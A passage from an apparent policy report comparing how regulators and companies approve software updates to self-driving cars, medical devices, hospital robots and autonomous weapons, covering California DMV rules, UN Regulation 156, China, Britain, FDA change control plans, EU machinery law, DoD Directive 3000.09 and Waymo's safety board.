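3. raising the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour above the one in the permit;
4. driving in a new geographic area;
5. removing a restriction or difficult condition, such as bad weather, that the permit identifies;
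6. adding a make or model of vehicle;
7. changing the days or hours of operation.

An ordinary software release is not on the list. The company could replace its entire driving model without asking for approval, as long as the cars kept to the roads, speeds, hours and other limits in the permit.

The freeway release falls under the second item and perhaps the third. If the permit allows 45 miles per hour and the new model drives at 65, the speed increase alone requires approval, whereas an increase from 50 to 65 would not. The previous list, in California DMV's *Amendment of Application* (2018), had only the first five items. Its speed rule covered any increase of more than 15 miles per hour but didn't specify a starting point, so a company could perhaps have avoided approval by raising the speed in several small steps. The new wording measures every increase from the approved permit.

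To amend its permit, the company pays $3,275, describes an updated safety case and completes at least 25,000 autonomous test miles on public roads throughout the intended operational design domain, or 250,000 for heavy trucks. Twenty cars each driving 250 miles a day would finish the 25,000 miles in five days. That is too few miles to measure rare events such as crashes well. Even if the cars had no crashes, the test would show with 95% confidence only that they crash less than about once every 8,300 miles, while American drivers have a police-reported crash roughly once every half a million miles. Most of the argument for safety therefore has to come from the safety case, which can draw on simulation as well as road tests.

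The DMV has 30 business days to tell the company whether the application is complete, and another 30 to point out deficiencies. Those two steps can take 12 weeks, and the regulations set no deadline for the final decision. For cars without a driver, the DMV must also wait 30 days after a public notice. It must approve a complete application once it is satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident or injury. It may consult outside experts, and local governments receive written notice of the roads, dates and hours, but neither can block approval.

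To avoid waiting, the company might install the new model immediately for city streets and keep the freeway function locked until approval. The list seems to allow this, since it covers changes that make a vehicle "capable of operation" on a new type of road, and a car with the freeway function locked arguably isn't. But the DMV can immediately suspend a company's permit if its vehicles have undisclosed autonomous functions, so a careful company would tell the DMV about the locked function before installing it.

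According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the draft rules for testing permits would have required companies to submit a modified safety case within ten business days of any material change to its core elements. The DMV dropped this broader duty after commenters objected that it was unclear which changes were "material" and that reporting them all would be a burden. Companies now have to submit the safety case only with an application or on request. The deployment rules on amendments contain no such duty either, so the department could hold a safety case for a model that the company replaced months ago. Companies must report changes to the information or certifications in an application within ten business days or risk suspension. The DMV might read this as covering some software changes, but the report would come after the change.

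The rules require some upgrades. A company must certify that it will update its system as needed to improve safety and keep up with changes in traffic law. If someone else owns the car, the company may not let it drive itself on public roads until the car has installed the available updates of this kind, so an owner who refuses them can't use automated driving there.

An urgent fix needs no approval if it isn't on the list, but a company that reports a safety defect to NHTSA must send the DMV a copy the same day. Taken literally, the seventh item would require a company that stopped running at night after a crash to get an amendment approved, because its hours of operation would change. The DMV probably wouldn't punish a company for taking its cars off the road, but a rule that covered only longer hours would make clear that cutting hours needs no approval.

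The California DMV can also act after a software change. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), its announcement of the rules, lists limits it can impose on fleet size, location, speed and weather. For example, the DMV could bar the cars from freeways but let them keep using the new model on city streets. According to Inside Global Tech, since July 2026 police officers can also issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic rule, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. These notices could alert the DMV to a bad software release that it never reviewed.

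A company that carries passengers needs a second permission, from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates hired passenger transport. Under the framework the commission adopted in 2020, the DMV judges the driving and the commission judges how the service protects its passengers. The company must get the DMV's permit first. A driverless service also needs a passenger safety plan, and the company must submit a revised plan to the commission if a change in operations would materially affect it. Adding freeway driving could well require a revised plan, because a passenger whose taxi breaks down on a freeway shoulder cannot simply get out and walk away. Members of the public can protest the filing but cannot veto it. A company that delivers only parcels would need only the DMV's approval.

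### The UN system

Under type approval, a public authority examines a vehicle design before the maker may sell it. The approval covers every vehicle built to that design. Under a 1958 UN agreement, most European countries, Japan and others recognise each other's approvals if they were granted under shared regulations. Software complicates this arrangement because an update can change thousands of cars overnight so that they no longer match the approved design.

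Under UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, the approval authority certifies the system a vehicle maker uses to sort and manage software updates. The authority or a technical service audits the system, and the certificate lasts up to three years. For every update, the maker must work out which vehicles can take it, whether it affects any approved system, and whether it affects safety or adds a function, and must keep a record for the authority to inspect. If the maker finds no effect on an approval, it can send the update without asking the authority. Otherwise the maker must go to the authority, which may accept the change under the existing approval, extend the approval after further checks, or require a new one.

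The maker gives the approved software of each regulated system an identification number and changes it when an update leads to an extended or new approval. Inspectors can compare the number in the car with the one in the approval papers to check which software the car should have. But if the maker wrongly decides that an update, such as a retrained model, has no effect on the approval, the number stays the same and the car looks compliant.

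Regulation 156 also requires that a car can return to its previous software version or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway. This safeguard would not cover a model that installs correctly but misjudges merging traffic. There is no separate emergency route, so even an urgent fix has to wait for the authority if it affects an approval. Other fixes can go out at once.

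A new UN regulation will apply type approval to automated driving in general. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two texts, one for countries that use type approval and one for a wider group that includes the United States. Both rely more on the maker's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the working group's Japanese co-chair in session reports quoted by GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that makers must have audited safety management systems and show through simulation, track tests and road trials that their automated driving systems drive at least as well as a competent human.

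If the authority approved a system for city streets, adding freeways would change both the conditions the approval covers and the argument that the system is safe in them, so the maker could hardly treat the change as having no effect. Retraining the model for the same streets is harder to classify. The maker would assess the change first, and that assessment would determine whether the authority heard about it before release. Oversight based on safety cases therefore depends heavily on how much the system's behaviour has to change before the maker considers the old evidence out of date.

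One authority's approval can also apply in other countries. During the negotiations, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for authorities would also bind those that only receive an approval from abroad. The British representative answered that they would bind only the authority that grants it. The others must therefore rely on that authority's ability to judge a safety case, much as approvers in the hospital example relied on the vendor's test report.

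The type-approval text was not yet in force in December 2026. Under a United Nations treaty notice (2026), member countries have six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. It could therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, a longer wait than the "roughly one month" UN News gave. The European Union already has its own type-approval rule for fully automated vehicles, under which makers send the authority data from vehicles in use.

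The companion text for the wider group does not change any country's rules by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each participating country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, or to send a written explanation if it concludes that it cannot. The June vote therefore does not require American companies to get new federal permission for freeway driving.

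### China

Two Chinese authorities share control of vehicle software updates. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology admits vehicle models to the market, and the State Administration for Market Regulation handles recalls. In February 2025 they issued a joint notice that tightened the rules on over-the-air updates and tied those rules to both market admission and recalls. A carmaker must file each update with the ministry before sending it, even if the update is too minor to need approval.

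The filing system that the ministry introduced in 2022 has several tiers. If an update does not change the vehicle's safety, emissions, energy use or theft protection, the maker can proceed once it has filed. If an update changes any of these, the maker must also submit evidence that the vehicle still meets the rules. If an update changes technical parameters under which the ministry admitted the model, the maker must first get the admission amended. Updates to automated driving at level 3 or above need the ministry's approval.

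The driverless taxis in the example are above level 3, so the ministry would have to approve the new model even if it stayed on city streets. This is the main difference from California, where only the freeway part needs consent. The company would also need permission from the local authorities where its taxis run. For a car that a human driver supervises, the tier would depend on how the update changed the car's performance and admitted parameters.

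A fix for a safety defect counts as a recall even when it arrives by over-the-air update, and the maker must file a recall plan with the market regulator. A company that wants to release a fix quickly may therefore have to deal with two authorities. Until the fix is released, the company can ask drivers to stop using the faulty function, which limits the harm from the delay if they comply.

China's technical standards add requirements for the vehicle and its maker. Since January 2026, a mandatory standard for software updates has applied to new models, with requirements similar to those of UN Regulation 156. Another, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers driver-assistance systems that leave the driver responsible. According to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026), it sets separate requirements for basic single-lane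 systems, basic multi-lane systems and navigation-assisted driving, and assesses them through track tests, road trials and documents. An upgrade that let a single-lane system follow a route along a freeway would move it from the first category to the third. Gasgoo reports that 70% of new passenger cars in China have combined driving assistance and more than 30% of models offer navigation-assisted driving.

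The Chinese representative at the UN negotiations described a national regulation for automated driving that is based on the UN draft but has additional and more detailed provisions. China may therefore adopt much the same safety principles as Europe but control individual updates more closely.

### Britain

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the carmaker or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. When a vehicle travels without anyone on board who could take charge, a licensed operator oversees the journey and deals with problems such as breakdowns. One company can hold both roles.

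The Secretary of State for Transport authorises a vehicle if it can drive itself safely and legally in particular places and circumstances. An authorisation for city streets would not cover motorways, so the developer would need a new or varied one before using the freeway release there. Regulations and the conditions of each authorisation will determine how much of the model the developer could replace on the same streets without asking for approval.

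The Act does not require the operator's approval for software releases, so an operator could be responsible for passengers stranded on a motorway at night because of a release it had no power to refuse. It could ask for a veto in its contract with the developer, as a hospital might with a robot vendor, but a small operator might have little bargaining power.

Most of this system is not yet in force. The Act became law in May 2024, and the government plans to put it fully into effect in the second half of 2027, after writing the detailed regulations. In 2025, ministers announced that they would bring forward small commercial pilots to spring 2026 under a separate permit for automated passenger services. The permit for a taxi-like service requires consent from the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. British local authorities can therefore block such a service,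 while Californian cities only receive notice of it.

### Approval in advance or policing afterwards

Officials who defend approval in advance argue that a change can make an acceptable vehicle dangerous. California DMV says it kept the power to refuse changes to testing permits because such changes may affect the operational design domain, the vehicle's technology or its safety features. It considers it essential to assess whether they bring new or increased risks to the public. A recall cannot help the first person a faulty car hits. Officials at the UN also hope that common rules will build trust and spare manufacturers from having to meet different national requirements.

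The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's main trade group, defends self-certification in comments to NHTSA. It supports adopting the UN text but objects to several of its requirements. The group says the American approach lets makers choose how to reach a defined safety outcome. It argues that requirements for internal processes and documents do not set a minimum level of safety and depend on the reviewer's judgement. The group adds that outside reviewers may lack the technical capacity to assess automated driving across complex situations.

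The Alliance's strongest point is about measurement. The UN text requires a system to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", but it gives no baseline for comparison and no method of proving equivalence. An authority that can't measure whether a system meets the standard might approve or refuse versions almost at random, like the coin-tossing approver on the hospital's panel. Enforcement after deployment has the same weakness, though, because NHTSA also needs a standard for deciding when a system that drives badly has a defect.

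The group also wants clearer rules on changes to the operational design domain after certification, such as adding freeways. It argues that makers already have reason to define that domain precisely, because a vague definition increases the testing they must do. That is true when a maker tests thoroughly, but a maker that wants to enter a new market quickly has an incentive to describe freeways as a small extension of what it has already tested.

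Both approaches can lead to deaths or injuries when they go wrong, and a rough calculation with invented numbers shows how the harms compare. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars drives a total of 100,000 freeway miles a day, replacing human drivers who would cause one injury crash per million miles. A bad software release causes two per million miles, and a good one causes half of one. After 30 days, the bad release would have caused about six crashes, compared with three for human drivers. Even if the cars were no worse than human drivers, six or more crashes would happen about 8% of the time, so a regulator might hesitate to act. After 12 weeks, the expected numbers would be about 17 and 8, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, and the bad release would have caused roughly eight extra injury crashes.

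A 12-week review before release would prevent those eight injury crashes if it caught the fault. If the release was good, the same wait would allow about four injury crashes that the new model would have avoided. With these numbers, even a perfect review would prevent more crashes than it allowed only if more than a third of the releases it examined were bad. A developer with strong internal testing should have a much smaller share of bad releases, which favours a short review. A company could also start with 50 cars instead of 1,000. A bad release would then do a twentieth of the extra harm over the same period, but crash counts would take 20 times as long to reveal it. Regulators who rely on enforcement after release therefore need earlier signs of trouble, such as the system failures and hard-braking events that California now makes companies report.

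Delay would do even more harm if the release were an urgent fix for cars already on the freeway. California's officials removed one proposed trigger from the testing rules because it "may unduly delay changes that could enhance interactions with first responders".

Under each kind of control, the developer still describes its own change. California can enforce its road-type rule fairly easily, because anyone can see a driverless taxi on a freeway. But the state doesn't require a company to tell anyone before releasing a retrained model that leaves cyclists less room on the same city streets, a change outsiders can't see. UN Regulation 156 at least requires the maker to record why it thought such a change needed no approval, and an auditor can later challenge the reasoning. China's ministry receives a filing for every over-the-air update, so it can question the maker's description before the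 update goes out.

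## How rules for medical devices, machinery and weapons divide approval

Under most vehicle rules, developers judge whether their own changes need approval, but rules for other machines limit that discretion in different ways. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a list of future changes to a medical device before the maker develops them. European machinery law treats anyone who makes a large, unplanned change as the machine's new manufacturer. The US Department of Defense requires three senior officials to agree before it fields certain autonomous weapons.

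### Authorising changes in advance

According to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, medical device makers generally have to apply to the FDA again when a software change could significantly alter a device's safety and effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan spares them some of these applications. The maker lists planned changes in the plan and submits it with the application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later make those changes without applying again. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) suggests that such plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to change over time.

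The latest guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the planned modifications, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. The guidance isn't legally binding, as Knobbe Martens notes. But in 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to authorise these plans, and a maker that relies on an authorised plan has to follow it.

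An automated insulin pump shows how a plan works. A sensor under the skin estimates the wearer's glucose every few minutes, and software predicts future levels and adjusts the insulin dose. Too much insulin can make the wearer pass out. The maker might want to keep retraining the prediction model on data from new users.

The plan starts with a description of modifications, which lists each planned change in enough detail to test it. The pump's maker might write that it will retrain the prediction model up to twice a year and send the same version to every pump, without changing the sensor or the maximum dose. The maker should also state whether pumps will install new versions automatically.

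The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. It also sets the pass marks, which need careful design because the average result can improve while one group gets worse. Suppose 90% of wearers are adults and 10% are children, and both groups spend 2% of the day with low blood sugar. A retrained model cuts this to 1.6% for adults but raises it to 3% for children. The overall average falls to 1.74%, even though children spend about 14 more minutes a day with low blood sugar. Only a separate pass mark for children would stop this version from being released.

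In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the protocol controls the risks. The maker also considers how changes might combine. For example, a retrained model and a faster response to high glucose might each be safe alone, but if the pump had both, a wrong prediction could lead to a larger overdose.

If a version fails its tests, the maker records the failure and doesn't release that version. It can then train and test another, which creates the same problem as resubmitting an upgrade to a lone approver. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40%. A good plan would limit the number of attempts or require any version that passes to pass again on new data.

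A plan can't change the device's intended use, so the maker couldn't use one to turn the pump into a device for another disease. Extending the pump to pregnant women would also be a poor candidate for a plan, because they need tighter glucose control and the maker would probably need new clinical evidence. A promise to "improve the algorithm" wouldn't qualify either, because it is too vague to test.

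If a change falls outside the plan, the ordinary rules apply. The maker must submit a new application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Otherwise it records its reasoning and goes ahead. The guidance has a flowchart for these decisions (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Loosening a pass mark also generally requires a new application, because it changes the plan itself. For devices on the FDA's most common route to market, known as 510(k), an update that only closes a security hole can usually be released at once, without a new application.

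Under a plan, people who work for the maker approve each version, and neither the wearer nor the wearer's doctor has a vote. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality-system rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires a maker to review, verify and approve a design change before implementing it, and to validate it where appropriate. The FDA does not specify the approvers' job titles, so the maker's own procedures determine who signs. They might require the heads of engineering, quality and clinical affairs to agree, or let one qualified person decide. FDA inspectors can examine the records later.

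The main objection is that the FDA approves a test without seeing the results, and the maker, which wants to ship the new version, decides whether it passed. Defenders can reply that waiting can harm patients. Suppose 100,000 people wear the pump and have ten episodes of severe low blood sugar per 100 wearers a year, and a new version would cut this to nine. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers. A three-month delay would allow 250 episodes that the new version would have prevented.

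A bad version could do much more harm than a good one prevents. If it doubled the rate of episodes, it would cause 2,500 extra ones in three months. For FDA review to prevent more episodes than it allowed, more than one in eleven of the versions that passed the maker's own tests would have to be this bad, even if reviewers caught every one. A plan therefore works well if the maker's tests are good, so the FDA examines those tests before authorising the plan.

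### Making the modifier responsible

In the European Union, the manufacturer of a machine assesses it, declares that it meets the legal requirements and attaches the CE mark. For some products, an independent "notified body" must take part in the assessment. A later "substantial modification" restarts this process. The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) define that term differently.

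| | AI Act | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Planned changes | Exempt if the provider (the Act's word for the developer) covered them in the first assessment | Exempt if the manufacturer foresaw or planned them |
| Unplanned changes that count | Those that affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI or alter the intended purpose | Those that create a hazard or increase a risk, and so require either new protective devices that involve changing the safety controls, or extra measures for stability or strength |
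| Who becomes responsible | Whoever makes the change | Whoever makes the change, except a non-professional who alters a machine for their own use |
| Example | The AI in a surgical robot | A hospital delivery robot |
| Start date | 2 August 2028 for AI in products | 20 January 2027 |

Suppose a hospital retrains the model that recognises tissue in its surgical robot, using recordings of its own operations. If the original provider hadn't planned for this change and it affects compliance, Article 25 of the EU's AI Act makes the hospital the provider of the altered system. Article 43(4) then requires a new assessment, even if no other hospital will use the system. The original provider must give the hospital the information and technical access it needs. A 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, added fines for breaching this duty.

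Article 43(4) also has an exemption that is similar to an FDA plan. If an AI system keeps learning in service, the provider can describe the expected changes in the first assessment, and those changes then don't count as substantial.

The same amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk AI in products to August 2028. If a surgical robot model is already on the market by then, the requirements apply only once its maker significantly changes the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This gives the maker a reason to hold back a beneficial upgrade that would bring the whole system under the new rules.

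Delivery robots are machinery, and the 2026 amendment took machinery out of most of the AI Act, including Articles 25 and 43(4). The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing them, but cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

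Under the Machinery Regulation, a hospital could become a robot's legal manufacturer by changing its software. Suppose technicians there install another company's navigation software, and the robot now drives faster than its manual allows and needs a second laser scanner connected to the emergency stop. The change is digital, the manufacturer didn't plan it, and it requires a new protective device. According to Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation*, whoever makes such a change must carry out a full conformity assessment and attach a new CE mark. If the technicians had only raised the speed within a range given in the manual, the hospital would not have become the manufacturer.

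Moving the unaltered robot into the public lobby is a harder case. The move widens the robot's operational design domain without modifying the machine, so the regulation's definition may not cover it. The hospital still has duties under workplace safety law, but it might not need anyone's approval.

Any machine, including a robot, that reaches the EU market before 20 January 2027 stays under the previous law, the 2006 Machinery Directive, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). But the engineering company Elomatic says a significant modification after that date requires a new assessment. A hospital that buys a robot in December 2026 could therefore come under the new regulation if it significantly modifies the robot a year later.

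A notified body must also take part in the assessment if a machine uses "self-evolving" machine learning for a safety function. It is debatable whether this includes a model frozen after training. In many delivery robots, a separate laser scanner and safety controller handle emergency stops, so the vendor could argue that the navigation model has no safety function.

The strongest objection to making whoever modifies a robot responsible is that an operator often can't do the manufacturer's job. A hospital, for example, doesn't have the robot's training data or test results. The AI Act's duty to cooperate would help, but it no longer applies to machinery. The 2026 amendment also doesn't list it among the provisions that the new machinery requirements must reflect, so the hospital might have to rely on its contract with the vendor.

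The cost of a new assessment also discourages changes that suit only one site. If an assessment cost €60,000, a hospital with ten robots would pay €6,000 per robot, while a vendor with 2,000 robots would pay €30. A children's hospital that wants its robots to recognise crawling toddlers might find that only the vendor can afford the change.

Supporters of the rule can reply that the person who alters a machine is best placed to prevent any harm that results. If the original manufacturer stayed responsible for every alteration, it might lock its software to stop anyone else from changing it. The rule also lets an operator make small changes without asking permission, and the exemption for planned changes gives manufacturers a reason to think ahead.

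### Duties of makers, integrators and users

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, in 2025. *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety* calls this the first major revision since 2011. Part 1 is for manufacturers and, according to ANSI, covers hazards they can reasonably foresee. Part 2 is for integrators, and ISO limits it to hazards they can reasonably foresee.

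The international standard has no part written for users. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* advises them to read the section of Part 2 on what the integrator must give them, including a manual that explains the installation's intended use and limits. The manual can also matter legally, because it helps show which later changes the supplier foresaw.

Suppose a robot arm sorts blood samples in a hospital laboratory. The integrator has put a light curtain in front of it, which stops the arm when someone walks through. Engineers commonly assume that a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second. If new firmware makes the arm take 0.05 seconds longer to stop, the curtain needs to be 8 centimetres further from the arm. The manufacturer knows about the longer stopping time but not where the curtain is, and the hospital may know neither, so someone has to tell the integrator about the firmware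 before the hospital installs it.

ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, does not give the integrator or the user a veto over the manufacturer's updates. It is voluntary, though a contract can make it binding. It doesn't cover the delivery robot, which is a mobile vehicle, but knowledge is divided in much the same way for the delivery robot as for an industrial robot.

### Joint approval of autonomous weapons

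The US Department of Defense uses approval in series for some weapons. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. Unless the weapon is exempt, three officials must approve it before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second approval is required before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

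Before development, the officials check the design, a preliminary legal review and the plans for testing. Before fielding, they check that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures. They must also verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, so approval depends partly on how easily the military can upgrade the weapon later.

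If each of the six approvals independently passed 90% of good weapons, as in the earlier arithmetic, 53% would get through all six. But two of the officials sign at both stages, and the same working group advises the officials each time, so their judgements are far from independent. The share of good weapons that get through is therefore probably higher than 53%, but so is the chance that everyone misses the same fault, compared with independent reviews.

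Several kinds of weapon don't need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected;
- weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment such as missiles;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way;
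- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Military lawyers still review exempt weapons, and engineers still test them.

Upgrades can require another senior review. Suppose the officials have approved a drone that searches a desert for air-defence radars and attacks the ones it finds. The directive requires new approvals before development and again before fielding if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the drone falls outside the scope of the first approval. Adding trucks to its targets or using it over a city would almost certainly require new approvals, but retraining it to recognise the same radars more accurately probably would not. The military service that owns the weapon has to decide whether a change needs new approvals before it submits anything, though it can ask the working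 group for advice.

All changes made after initial operational testing need some retesting, even those that don't require new signatures. Engineers must check that the change has not degraded critical safety features, using automated tools where feasible, and look for new operating states. A drone's states, for example, might be searching, tracking and attacking. If an upgrade changed how the drone searches, testers would examine that state again. If the upgrade let it go straight from searching to attacking, the Pentagon's director of operational testing could order new tests of the whole system.

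Critics mainly object that officials can avoid the senior review, because the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole and cites a Pentagon spokesperson's reported statement in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Breaking Defense points out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that all those that did had received waivers. Outsiders can't tell which, and the Pentagon declined to comment when DefenseScoop asked about particular weapons for *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

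Defenders can argue that soldiers may die while officials review a weapon, and that a waiver still makes one senior civilian accountable. Congress has also started to monitor the process more closely. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that the secretary must tell the defence committees about changes to the directive within 30 days and report each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises a provision on notification of waivers. If Congress publishes these reports, outsiders could learn whether the review ever stops anything.

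### Orders to move faster in 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued a strategy to speed up its use of AI. Under the strategy, a primary criterion in future purchases is whether the latest models can be deployed within 30 days of their public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive requirements that are not in statute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said obstacles in areas such as testing and contracting "are now treated as operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

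The 30-day target covers AI purchases in general and doesn't repeal Directive 3000.09. But the directive is department policy, so the board could perhaps waive some of its testing requirements. If a new model arrived every month and retesting took three months, a weapon would always run an outdated version unless officials shortened the tests or approved a range of future models in advance. The directive allows for advance approval, because a senior review can set limits within which later versions need only testing.

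In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the list of signatories and exemptions may have changed.

Unlike the hospital, the government can also block some updates to the systems it operates. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. Companies must not be able to disable such a system either. This protects soldiers from an unexpected update during a mission, but a developer that discovers a dangerous fault may have to wait for permission to fix it. The developer must still judge which changes are "material".

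*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which selects targets and directs drones should count as an autonomous weapon under the directive, even if it runs on a server far from the drones. Otherwise the military could upgrade that software without a senior review, as long as it didn't change the drones. The paper also says the military should experiment with autonomy now, but a wider definition could slow that down by sending many more upgrades to the same few officials.

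The Pentagon will buy and field some weapons faster whatever the updated directive contains. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo meant to reform the lengthy process for buying and fielding weapons that destroy drones. Supervised weapons that defend bases against drone attacks are already exempt from senior review, so the memo can speed up only their other approvals.

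The Pentagon also relies on the people who use these systems. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, it said its directive states that a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the 2023 text requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and permits weapons that choose targets without further human input. An operator who confirmed every target might catch some of a bad upgrade's mistakes, but the directive doesn't require operators to do this.

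### Which method would admit the hospital robot's new model?

The hospital's vendor has offered a navigation model that raises the robot's speed from 1.0 to 1.3 metres per second and lets it pass people at 50 centimetres instead of 80. The FDA wouldn't normally review a robot that only carries supplies, but the vendor and the hospital could write any of these methods into their contract.

The EU's machinery rule would probably allow the new model most easily. A change the vendor had planned wouldn't count as a substantial modification. An unplanned change would count only if it required a new protective device or extra measures for stability or strength. If the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by 1 metre per second every second, it needs 80 centimetres to stop from the old speed and about 1.24 metres from the new one. To allow for the longer distance, the vendor might only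 have to make the existing laser scanner respond to obstacles further ahead. Passing people more closely wouldn't require a new device either, although it increases the risk to a patient on crutches. The vendor could reasonably decide against a new assessment, and the hospital would have no veto unless its contract provided one.

Under an agreement like an FDA plan, whether the vendor could release the new model would depend on the changes the vendor had listed. A plan that covered only retraining within the old speed and distance limits would exclude it. If the plan allowed speeds up to 1.3 metres per second and passing distances down to 50 centimetres, the vendor could release the model as soon as it passed the agreed tests. The hospital would have agreed to the plan perhaps years earlier, and would have needed to insist then on a test with people on crutches.

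The model would most likely be stopped if the vendor's head of safety, the hardware maker and the hospital's risk manager all had to sign off on it. The risk manager would gain little from medicines arriving 46 seconds sooner and might be held responsible if someone broke a hip. But the three could also approve the model for service corridors only, then decide about the lobby after seeing how close the robots came to staff.

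## What companies publish about their own approval procedures

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, attaches conditions of this kind to its own releases. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by nine Waymo employees (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), explains who approves a new version and on what evidence. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, no self-driving company had published this much about its safety process before. Documents like these describe how approval should work, but they are a poor guide to how strict it is. Favarò and colleagues, for example, don't report how many releases Waymo has refused.

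Waymo runs the review before it deploys safety-relevant software, moves into a new area or introduces a new type of vehicle. A retrained driving model for use on the same streets would therefore normally need approval from Waymo's own Safety Board, even though California wouldn't require an application. Waymo still has to decide which updates are relevant to safety.

### Who decides at Waymo

Each method Waymo uses to evaluate safety has an owner, a specialist who oversees it and recommends the targets a release should meet. For each release candidate, the owners write reports on how the candidate performed and present their findings. A steering committee of senior technical staff and managers reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board makes the final decision and remains accountable for the whole process.

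The same people set the targets before the evaluation starts. Owners recommend them, the committee turns them into formal guidance, and the board approves that guidance, with or without changes. Setting a target in advance makes it harder to excuse a poor result later. But the board that judges the release also approved the targets, and since Waymo doesn't publish all of them, outsiders can't tell whether the board relaxes them from one release to the next.

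Only the board gives consent in Waymo's three-tier process, so the tiers are not three successive approvals. The committee and the board rely on the same reports, so they are likely to miss the same faults. Waymo reduces this risk somewhat by letting senior leaders question the technical experts directly. Favarò and colleagues don't say how many people sit on the board or whether they must all agree.

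### The twelve criteria

The reports cover twelve criteria, which fall roughly into three groups.

| Group | Criteria | What Waymo looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Avoiding collisions; predicted collision rate; obstructing traffic; obeying traffic rules; behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists; situations that could cause severe injuries | Results from simulation and road driving |
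| Safety processes | System safety analysis; verification and validation; risk management; monitoring in the field | Whether staff have done the required work and dealt with the risks they found |
| Attacks and bugs | Cybersecurity; cautious estimates of how much harm each bug could do | How likely an attack is to succeed, and the worst plausible result of an attack or bug |

For the collision avoidance criterion, Waymo tests the software in simulated conflicts that another road user starts, such as a car cutting across its path. It compares the software with a reference driver, for example a model of a sober human who is always watching the conflict. Each scenario counts for or against the release depending on whether the software does better or worse than this driver. Each group of scenarios has its own minimum score, so a release can do worse than the reference driver in some scenarios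 and still pass.

The predicted collision rate combines real collisions and near misses with simulated ones. Waymo compares the result with a human benchmark and with its own earlier releases. For an upgrade, the comparison with earlier releases matters more. If human drivers have one injury crash per million miles and the current version has one per two million, a new version with one per 1.5 million would be safer than human drivers but would have more injury crashes than the version it replaced.

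Some of this evidence comes from miles that earlier versions drove. Those miles are less useful if a retrained model drives differently, so the reviewers have to judge how much of the old record still applies.

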